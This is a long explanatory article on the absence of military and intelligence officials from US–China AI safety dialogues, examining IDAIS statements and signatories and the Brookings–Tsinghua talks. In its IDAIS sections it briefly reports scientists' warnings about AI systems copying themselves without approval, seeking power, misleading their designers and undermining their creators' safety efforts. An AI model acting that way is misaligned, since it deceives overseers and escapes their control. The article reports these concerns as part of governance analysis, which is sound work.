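# Absence of military and intelligence officials from cross-border AI safety dialogues

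## Official and unofficial talks, and who counts as a defense or intelligence official

Cross-border AI safety dialogues are meetings where people from rival countries, above all the United States and China, discuss how artificial intelligence could cause harm and what both sides might do about it. Governments run some. Scientists, universities and think tanks run many others, which serving members of the armed forces and intelligence agencies seldom attend. Two of the most prominent unofficial series are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have gathered senior scientists since 2023, and a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Armies and intelligence agencies use AI in settings where an error could start or widen a war, so it matters whether anyone responsible for those uses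 takes part.

### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who attends and in what role. Track I talks are official meetings between governments, whose delegates speak for their states and can commit them. On September 20, 2026, for example, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Within a week the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a standing dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

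Official talks on AI need not involve military officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry placed the September exchange under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, and the officials named in these accounts all hold economic posts. White House staff and diplomats led an earlier official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the National Security Council and the State Department on the American side and the Foreign Ministry on the Chinese side.

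The two militaries have their own official channel. On November 2 and 3, 2026, Cynthia Carras, a civilian in the Department of War (the name of the US Department of Defense since September 2025), met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to discuss crisis communication. The department's summary, which appears in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), does not mention AI. Public accounts therefore suggest that even in Track I talks, the people who discuss AI are not the ones who discuss how to keep a military incident from escalating.

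In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join outside experts, but they take part in a private capacity and make no binding commitments. One well-documented example is a June 2012 meeting on nuclear weapons in Maui, Hawaii. Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs (2013), in *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue*, describe eight Chinese participants and some twenty-five Americans. The Chinese group consisted of senior PLA officers (most on active duty, the rest retired), think tank experts and a university scholar. Observers came from the State Department, the Department of Defense and Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. A Pentagon agency paid for the meeting.

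Track II talks are between people outside government. In May 2024, around the time of the official meeting in Geneva, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand to work on standards for testing military AI. For its article *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, DefenseScoop interviewed one of the Americans, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

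The line between Track 1.5 and Track II is loose, so a meeting's label alone is a poor guide to who attended. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, says there is no hard-and-fast rule, and that a meeting can still be called Track II if a few officials attend in an unofficial capacity. The Pentagon-funded nuclear talks in Beijing and Hawaii began as Track II meetings of this kind and became Track 1.5 as more officials came. Some participants hold no office but remain, in the words of *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, "very close to their governments".

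Organizers of many unofficial meetings also promise participants that nobody will attribute remarks to them. The best-known version is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that wrote it. Under the rule, participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. An officer can then try out an idea without being quoted by name in the press.

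Anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to interpret what was said at a meeting. In *Northeast Asia Rivals Come Together to Discuss Geopolitical Fault Lines*, Ryan (2024) describes a Track 1.5 meeting in Tokyo of 65 academics, officers and officials from five countries. Ryan names several diplomats who attended but attributes the remarks in debate to unnamed speakers. One Chinese speaker warned that China would go to war unless Beijing believed that peaceful reunification with Taiwan remained possible. The reader cannot tell whether this speaker was a general or a professor, which would change what the warning is evidence of.

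### Who might attend, and what they can bring

A serving officer may know how a force plans, trains and passes orders, at least within one specialty. Pacific Forum (2019), a think tank in Hawaii, summarized a 2011 Track 1.5 meeting where one of three Chinese major generals came from the Second Artillery, then China's nuclear missile force, and took an active part throughout. But officers may not be free to discuss what they know. American participants told Wheeler that their Chinese counterparts shied away from anything operational. In Maui, when Americans asked how a nuclear crisis might escalate, the Chinese side kept returning to its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. It also said that "war control", a common term in PLA writing, had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

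The United States Institute of Peace, whose staff have run such talks, says in its explainer on the tracks that taking part in a private capacity lets officials go beyond their government's talking points. But David Santoro, who organized nuclear dialogues with China, recalls in *US China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) that the Chinese side offered mainly "pre-cooked talking points" in early rounds. Chinese participants have also told Americans that they hold coordination sessions before they travel. By 2012, in the seventh year of the Hawaii series, Glosny and colleagues reported that there were few boilerplate complaints and that most of the discussion was fairly open. The candor seems to have come more from years of meeting the same people than from the talks' formal status, which fits Wheeler's conclusion that the value of such talks builds slowly.

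Civilian defense officials write policy and come to talks with instructions. They may know less than an officer about how a unit operates, but more about what their minister would accept. In official (Track I) talks, they can make limited commitments. In November 2026, Carras and Wang agreed that it was important to advance practical communication measures, but officials at their level could hardly have promised to change how either force uses a weapon.

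Intelligence officers are the hardest to classify. They may not discuss with a rival what their agencies collect or how, and they have good reason not to identify themselves. A former senior US official who took part in the talks with Shanahan told DefenseScoop that every meeting surely included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the American message would reach Beijing faster through intelligence channels. An intelligence service can therefore have someone listening at a meeting where nobody represents it and its own use of AI is never discussed.

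Scientists at military laboratories often understand what a system does and how it fails better than the officers who will operate it. Whether they count as officials depends on the occasion. In 1991 Danny Stillman, a physicist at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, made the first visit to China's weapons facilities. He headed the laboratory's Technical Intelligence Division, so he was both a laboratory scientist and an intelligence official. Formal exchanges between the two countries' laboratories followed from 1994 to 1998. Laboratory directors led the American delegations, and Wheeler counts these exchanges as Track I (official) talks.

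Former officials and retired officers bring experience and contacts. They can speak more freely than serving officials but cannot make commitments for their governments. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), "we are not the government". In Edelman's account, such talks explore ideas rather than policies, and governments keep total deniability about the results. Participants can still report back to government. Shanahan's group met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to see them again afterward, and the former official described debriefing old colleagues over a beer.

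Retirement can move a person from one category to another. Yao Yunzhu, a PLA specialist in nuclear policy, was a serving major general when she publicly questioned the US defense secretary at a Singapore security conference in 2013. By the time of a US–Chinese workshop on past nuclear dialogues in September 2020, she had retired and was an adviser to a Chinese military science association, according to The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy*. She kept her expertise but presumably lost her access to current plans and any authority to speak for the PLA.

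### Four ways to be absent

When no serving officer speaks for a military in a dialogue on AI, the cause can lie in quite different places.

Defense and intelligence officials are sometimes absent because nobody invited them. Organizers who see a meeting as a conversation among scientists may never contact the military, and governments that put AI on the agenda of trade talks will naturally send trade officials. An invitation might be enough to get defense and intelligence officials to attend.

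Governments sometimes refuse or restrict participation in talks. In November 2024 China's defense minister declined a meeting with the American side. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson 2024) described this as the first breakdown in those talks in a year. Wheeler found China reluctant to send its best-informed and best-connected strategists to unofficial meetings, and Chinese officials and military-affiliated think tanks had to give permission before space security could go on the agenda in Maui. On the American side, a long-running nuclear dialogue stalled after the first Trump administration withdrew its funding in 2019, according to a Reuters report relayed by Armenpress.

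Officers can also attend talks without representing their armed force as an institution, as is normal in Track 1.5. For talks in Beijing in 2013, USIP put Pentagon and State Department officials in the same delegation as a former national security adviser and a retired admiral. Officials in that position can explain, listen and report home, but nothing they agree to binds their departments. It is uncertain whether their reports affect policy. The Chinese co-host in Maui said the talks fed into official channels through the foreign and defense ministries, but Americans with long experience of such meetings complained to Wheeler that even modest ideas rarely became government action.

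Retired officials and officers may take the place of serving ones. At nuclear talks in a Shanghai hotel in March 2024, the Chinese delegation of scholars and analysts included several former PLA officers, and the Americans were former officials and scholars. The State Department knew of the meeting but did not take part. The Chinese participants said they were convinced China could win a conventional war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons. Dawn's version of the Reuters report, *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*, describes participants in such talks as generally able to speak with authority on their government's position. Their assurance is therefore informative, but it does not commit the force that holds the weapons.

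Published records often make it hard to tell which of these cases applies. Joint statements, such as those from IDAIS, list their signatories, and observers, aides and note-takers do not usually sign. Many observers at the 2011 meeting came from the Second Artillery, the Chinese defense ministry, the PLA General Staff and the PLA's armaments bureau, and a list of signatories would have shown none of them. Where the Chatham House Rule applies, the other participants are not allowed to reveal who attended. A missing name is therefore weak evidence that nobody from a defense establishment (the armed forces, the ministry that runs them and their research bodies) was present, though it is better evidence that nobody signed in that establishment's name.

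### The three uses at issue

Nuclear command (NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications) covers the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack and relay decisions on nuclear use. An AI system here might scan satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch and estimate for a watch officer how likely it is that an attack has begun. Its users would be the warning crews, their commanders and, ultimately, a national leader with perhaps minutes to decide.

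Weapons, targeting and military cyber operations form a broader group, covering AI that helps choose a target, guides a weapon toward it, or finds a flaw in an adversary's network and breaks in. The experts who later met in Thailand rehearsed a case of this kind in an exercise involving two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon belonging to one country hit an aircraft and killed the other's pilot, and the side responsible tried to show that an algorithm had gone wrong. The participants soon saw that in a tense relationship neither government would believe such an explanation unless its military had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness about the technology. Only the armed forces and the bodies that develop and test their weapons could do that work.

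Intelligence collection and analysis means gathering information about other states and groups, often in secret, and working out what it means. The Pentagon's Project Maven applied AI to images. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop described its purpose as drawing information from pictures and "perhaps" assisting in targeting. These uses are hard to separate, because an analyst may use a labeled image to write a report and a strike planner may use the same image to pick a building. A limit on AI in targeting could leave intelligence analysis unrestricted and still depend on knowing how its results were used.

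Bessent said in November 2026 that the official US–China dialogue on AI should let the two sides compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A standard for testing before release applies most directly to the companies that build the models. Warning crews, targeting staffs and intelligence analysts take orders from other authorities, and few of them attend official or unofficial meetings on AI risks. It is unclear whether an agreement reached without them could govern how they use AI.

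## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: who attends and what they sign

IDAIS publishes its statements. For its first four meetings, it also published the signatories' names and, in nearly every case, their posts. Readers can check whether anyone from a military or intelligence agency signed, and whether the signatories asked anything of the people who use AI in war.

### Origins, hosts and money

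Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who had founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on October 18–20, 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They released their statement on October 31, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists the partners as CHAI itself (Russell's research center at Berkeley), the nonprofit FAR AI, and the Ditchley Foundation.

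Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that event, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Another FAR.AI page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, rules out funding for the forum from corporate AI labs but names no donors.

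Each later meeting had a local partner. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted in Beijing in March 2024, and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, did so in Venice that September. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners in July 2025, and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative was the partner in London in April 2026. No armed force or defense ministry appears among the hosts.

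At three of the meetings, officials or politicians arrived after most of the work was done. In Beijing, the scientists agreed on a text on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. In Shanghai, they again met officials and executives after their technical discussions. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes how the scientists in Venice spent the first half of the program drafting before policy experts and former heads of state joined them. Former Irish president Mary Robinson, who was among those who joined later, signed the result. A defense official attending one of these later sessions would have had little left to negotiate.

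### Who signed

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. The table counts each person under their first listed post, so that anyone can repeat the count. Andrew Yao, for example, is counted under research institutes because the list gives the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute before Tsinghua. The one exception is Fu Ying, who has no listed post but is well known as a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

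| Background | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 11 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Research institute, think tank or nonprofit | 7 | 7 | 15 | 11 | 40 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Civilian government or intergovernmental body | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Former politician or diplomat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| No post given | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
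| Military | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence agency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All signatures | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 | 106 |

The 106 signatures belong to 58 people, many of whom signed more than once. None of them is listed as a retired officer or as holding a post in an armed force, a defense ministry or an intelligence agency. This evidence supports the claim that military and intelligence officials are absent from the dialogues.

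The six signatures from government bodies are all civilian. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed twice. The others came from Karine Perset of the OECD, Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank. No signatory is listed with a US government post. The categories overlap, since the table counts the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a research institute although it is a state body. Moving its one signatory, Zeng Yi, to the government row would add three signatures there and leave the military row at zero.

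Dan Baer and Benjamin Prud'homme, who each signed twice, and Maria Eitel, who signed once, are listed without posts, so the lists alone are not enough to classify them. FAR.AI's copy of the roster also adds McGurk to the Oxford and Beijing lists and Ya-Qin Zhang to the Venice list, but this does not affect the result. Job titles also don't show defense research grants, consulting work or past military service, any of which a professor might have.

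The lists are least informative about people who attended but did not sign. IDAIS's organizers say "senior Chinese officials" attended the follow-up sessions in Beijing and Shanghai, but do not give their names or ministries. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names one of the company heads in Beijing, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, but none of the officials. A military officer or a member of the security services could have attended, though nothing published suggests it.

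Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, also held separate meetings with officials in China around the time of that dialogue. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Both hold civilian posts. The meetings show that scientists can reach powerful people in China without going through the military, but they do not establish who attended the closed IDAIS sessions.

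Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four conveners as signatories and describes the rest of the group as AI researchers and governance experts. That fits the earlier pattern, but it is weaker evidence than a list of names and posts.

### Weapons and cyberattacks in the statements

The Oxford statement mentions weapons once, where its signatories warn that frontier AI systems (the most advanced general-purpose models) "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction". They also asked for red lines, limits that, if crossed, would require the developer to immediately shut down the system and every copy of it, but they did not yet say what those limits should be.

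Five months later in Beijing, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. The remaining two concern weapons and cyberattacks.

The weapons line forbids AI systems to make "actors" substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction than they would be without them, or to breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Read literally, "actors" covers a government laboratory using AI to design a better nuclear warhead as well as a terrorist cell working on a pathogen. The signatories did not say whether they meant to include the nuclear powers' own weapons programs. Including those programs would have been a much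 more radical demand. Apart from the treaty bans, the line covers only weapons design, so it would not rule out an AI system that picks targets for conventional missiles or advises a commander on whether to launch an existing nuclear weapon.

The cyber line rules out any system that can, on its own, carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". It limits what a system can do, so it would apply to any owner, including a military cyber unit. But it has two large gaps for such a unit. An operation in which a person directs each step is not autonomous, and one that steals secrets without breaking anything may cause no financial loss. The signatories set no figure for "serious" and did not define "equivalent harm".

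The means of enforcement fit companies much better than armies. The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size, so they could see the most advanced AI within their borders. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries whose rules fell short of global standards, as judged by an international audit, would lose access to global markets. But an army that builds a system for its own use does not need to sell it abroad. Registration would not help much either, because a government already knows about its own military systems, and registering them would not inform its rivals.

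The Venice meeting was about how to enforce the red lines set in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition", and contains nothing specific about weapons, cyberattacks or armed forces. This separation may make agreement easier, but much of what militaries do with AI is part of the competition that the signatories wanted to set aside.

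The Venice statement also comes closest to addressing state secrecy. The signatories called for research into "privacy-preserving and secure" ways to check a developer's claims about safety. They wrote that such methods might in the future let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. They suggested third-party audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. These would apply to military AI if a defense ministry declared its training runs, but the signatories did not discuss whether a ministry would do so or what should happen if it refused.

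The Shanghai statement returned to the danger of losing control of AI. According to summaries by IDAIS and Concordia AI, the signatories warned that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked developers for safety evaluations and monitoring, and asked the international community for verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design. Neither summary mentions weapons or armed forces.

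The word "military" does not appear in the English texts from Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London, and none of them discusses nuclear command. They mention nuclear matters only as history. The Beijing signatories recalled that scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, and the London signatories cited the Chernobyl accident as a warning about public trust.

### Who is asked to act

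The scientists addressed most of their requests to developers and to civilian authorities. In Oxford they asked developers to accept independent audits, share risk assessments with the relevant authorities and spend a third of their research budgets on safety. The Venice signatories wanted developers to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that a system's design is safe, to "domestic authorities" before releasing a model above a set level of capability. They seem to have meant bodies like the AI safety institutes that several governments had recently set up. States would fund these authorities and connect them through an international body.

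The texts contain no requests to armed forces or intelligence agencies, but they do not exempt military uses either. A defense laboratory that trains its own advanced model is a developer in the ordinary sense, so on a literal reading it would have to prove to a civilian regulator that the model was safe. Few defense ministries would accept that reading, and the signatories did not insist on it. A government could adopt all the recommendations for its companies without applying any of them to its forces.

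The absence of officers does not by itself explain the gap, since civilians have named military uses elsewhere. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at AI companies, signed a public letter calling for international red lines. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the letter's examples included bans on letting AI command nuclear arsenals or any lethal autonomous weapon. But people sign an open letter individually, while the IDAIS participants had to agree on wording with colleagues from rival countries in two or three days. Leaving out military questions may have helped make agreement possible, although no organizer has said so.

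### What the London Declaration adds

On April 17–19, 2026, the scientists met at the Royal Society in London to discuss AI-assisted attacks. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the declaration in English and in an official Chinese translation in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The declaration is the most detailed of the four full texts on cyberattacks and biological weapons. It names the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate, whereas the Oxford signatories had referred only to "leading AI nations".

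The signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They wrote that AI systems could already do in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected some damage whatever governments did.

In Beijing in 2024, the scientists said that no AI system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. By 2026 they were describing systems that seemed close to having this ability or already had it, and two of their six priorities on cyberattacks were ways to limit or delay access to such systems. Developers would give trusted defenders early access so that they could repair flaws before a wider release, and would check the identity of people using the most capable models. Governments and developers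 would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay. The signatories wanted a legal compact to set these levels because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

The signatories also asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, develop their own capacity to test models for cyberattack abilities, and pay for long-term repairs such as replacing old software. They proposed that states and companies exchange warning signs of attacks, and called cross-border arrangements among the leading AI countries "essential" for this.

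They wrote that AI systems were outperforming experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, and asked developers to restrict the riskiest biological capabilities to vetted users. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. They therefore proposed removing dangerous biological material from these models' training data, but admitted that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge. They also proposed giving authorities early access to potentially dangerous systems, under a tiered scheme like the one that grades biological laboratories by risk. Under their proposals, governments would require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and would invest in defenses against outbreaks while taking care that the research did not produce new means of attack.

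The threat throughout is the "non-state actor", which the two language versions define differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and ability to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote refers to actors without government authorization. A private hacking group working on a government's orders would seem to count under the English wording but not under the Chinese. Neither definition covers a military cyber command or an intelligence service. The signatories were asking states to keep certain capabilities away from others, not to give them up themselves. Governments may therefore find this easier to accept than the Beijing lines.

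Defense and intelligence bodies could still help carry out the declaration. The signatories asked governments to draw on their national cybersecurity agencies, and Britain's is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence service. The Chinese text also warns of risks to "national security systems", where the English has only "national security". Protecting such systems, or telling a rival about an attack on them, would require the consent of the people who run them.

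### The Singapore conference

Singapore's government convened a larger meeting of researchers in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, 2025) published a list of 111 participants. Of the first ten, three are university researchers (from Tsinghua, MIT and Oxford), three work for companies (two of them at OpenAI), and three work for research institutes or nonprofits. The tenth, Agnes Delaborde, heads a department at LNE, France's national testing laboratory. None of the ten has a military or intelligence post, but the other 101 participants could include someone from a defense establishment.

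Two of the ten, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Chaochao Lu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have also signed IDAIS statements, but the two processes have different aims. A list of research priorities guides what scientists and funders study, and a military can ignore it without breaking any rule. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes the aim of a second meeting, in May 2026, as encouraging public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with AI's capabilities. The people it names include researchers from Huawei, Japan's AI Safety Institute and several universities in Singapore and China.

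### Why the organizers chose scientists

FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) says the first IDAIS meeting was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction. Scientists are well suited to the first task, but the other two depend on governments listening. Ya-Qin Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in writing policy. Zhang is one of the conveners, and the published remark does not mention a specific law or regulation.

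Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, makes the fullest argument for relying on scientists. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, he compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He argues that corporate money and national security concerns have put AI development in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to correct that.

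Some IDAIS signatories are not disinterested in this sense. Nine of the 106 signatures came from people whose first listed affiliation is a company, such as Anthropic, ByteDance or Zhipu AI, and some of the professors also have business interests. The organizers were evidently willing to include people from one of the two groups that Gardels blames. They have not publicly explained why nobody from the other group, the security establishment, has signed, or said whether they invited anyone from it.

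## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the role of retired officers

Since it began in October 2019, the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has focused on military uses of AI, which the IDAIS scientists mostly left alone. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026. Former defense officials and retired officers have taken part, so the dialogue is a good test of how well they can stand in for serving officials and officers.

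### From a Beijing conference to 14 rounds

Brookings proposed the dialogue in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, a yearly security conference that Tsinghua holds in Beijing. After a session on AI governance, people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, and suggested a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round followed within three months. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account at a public event, recorded in an automated transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

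Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, recalled that talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals at the time. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at Go, had shown how fast AI was improving, and the two governments had little contact on the subject. Meserole and colleagues worried that each country would build up its military AI because the other was doing so, and that the buildup would eventually make war more likely. They began with only the two countries because, in Meserole's view, nuclear nonproliferation rules had also started between the superpowers.

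Fu led the first rounds with John Allen, then president of Brookings. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes three day-long meetings, held in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020, and online that October because of the pandemic. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings statement from spring 2024, says the teams meet in neutral countries. The later in-person rounds on record fit that description (Munich in February 2024, Bali that June, and Munich again in February 2025), but the first was held in Beijing.

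The dialogue is privately funded. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* names two sponsors besides the hosts: the Berggruen Institute, which later hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest founded. The dialogue therefore can't lose government funding, as the nuclear talks did in 2019, but it also means that no defense ministry commissioned the work or is waiting for the results.

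The organizers said little in public for years. Meserole said they decided at the outset to keep the talks private, which eased the pressure on participants. Fu and Allen described the first three rounds in December 2020, after the agreed confidentiality ended. Regular publication started only in 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open official talks on AI. Brookings wrote that the discretion was partly meant to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

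The principles the teams agreed on in 2020 would have constrained an army very little. They affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, in particular the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, and should operate under "appropriate" human oversight. The Chinese side also proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale from semi-automated to fully automated. The teams left harder questions open, such as whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, and whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's training data. By 2024 they had added the firmer principle that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed it that November, though the timing alone does not prove that the dialogue influenced them.

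### The officers and officials on each side

Allen, a four-star Marine Corps general, is the most senior officer on record in the dialogue. He commanded NATO and American forces in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2013 and then retired, six years before the first round. Colin Kahl, who had led the American team for about two years by January 2025, is a civilian. He was the Pentagon's top policy official, the under secretary of defense for policy, from 2021 to 2023, so his knowledge of American defense policy was much more recent than Allen's. Two other regular participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, worked in the White House.

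The Chinese officers had held less senior posts. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 team members, two of whom, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, are retired officers. Both were senior colonels, a rank just below major general, and had worked at the PLA's National Defense University, Xu as a research fellow in its Institute for Strategic Studies and Zhang as an associate professor in its National Security College. CISS does not give their retirement dates or mention any posts in operational units. They probably know PLA thinking and writing about war well, but may know less about how a missile brigade or a cyber unit works.

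CISS added that "a few important team members" preferred not to be identified. They could be serving officers, intelligence officials or businesspeople, so the team may have had military or intelligence members beyond the two retired officers. One named member, Liu Chong, directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Foreign analysts commonly link this think tank to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The link gives the ministry an easy way to hear about the talks, though it does not make Liu an intelligence officer.

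Staff of military universities have also been involved, and some probably count as serving officials. CISS's working group on AI terms included Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin, professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The membership list in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) marks Xu and Zhang as retired but not Zhu or Xie, which suggests that Zhu and Xie still worked for the PLA, whether in uniform or as civilian staff. They helped write the Chinese definitions, but it is unclear whether they ever met the Americans.

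Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, helped chair a session in Bali. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives Kerr's title but not the capacity in which they attended. If Kerr came as a Pentagon employee, the Bali round was closer to Track 1.5 than its Track II label suggests.

The two defense establishments therefore had closer ties to the talks than "unofficial" suggests, but only through their universities. None of these lists includes a serving commander, a staff officer, or an official from the Pentagon's policy offices or the Chinese defense ministry.

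### Memos, scenarios, games and glossaries

In the early rounds, each team sent the other a memo explaining its understanding of a topic before they met. Meserole thought the memos on how AI systems fail were the most valuable. Suppose American planners believe that Chinese engineers do not realize how easily an image-recognition system can mistake a bus for a missile launcher. The Americans will expect China to deploy such systems early and without safeguards, and they will be tempted to cut their own testing to keep up. Chinese planners who believe the same of the Americans will be tempted too. A memo that describes the failure correctly shows the other team that its counterparts understand the risk, which removes this reason to rush.

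Such a memo is good evidence of what its writers know but weak evidence of what their army does, because a professor can explain why image recognition fails without knowing whether any weapons office tests for such failures.

The teams then discussed hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote many of the scenarios and deliberately left unclear which country had caused the accident, so that participants could discuss the danger without defending their own side. Some scenarios dealt with the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, others with disinformation, and even the first set included AI and nuclear weapons. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready to discuss that subject and found that it was.

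The two teams took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found their choices revealing because each side picked the dangers that worried it most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, seems to thank a "senior counsel" for help with the scenarios. This is probably an automatic transcription error for "senior colonel", in which case a retired PLA officer helped write some of them.

At in-person meetings, the scenarios became games. Americans and Chinese joined the same team and worked through a conventional war in which an AI system's mistake threatened to widen the fighting. In Bali, more than 30 attendees split into groups to consider how a crisis might escalate and how to contain it. Lu came away thinking that AI gives commanders better information faster but also adds uncertainty that could lead to escalation. Lu also said that almost everyone wanted to keep a human in the loop.

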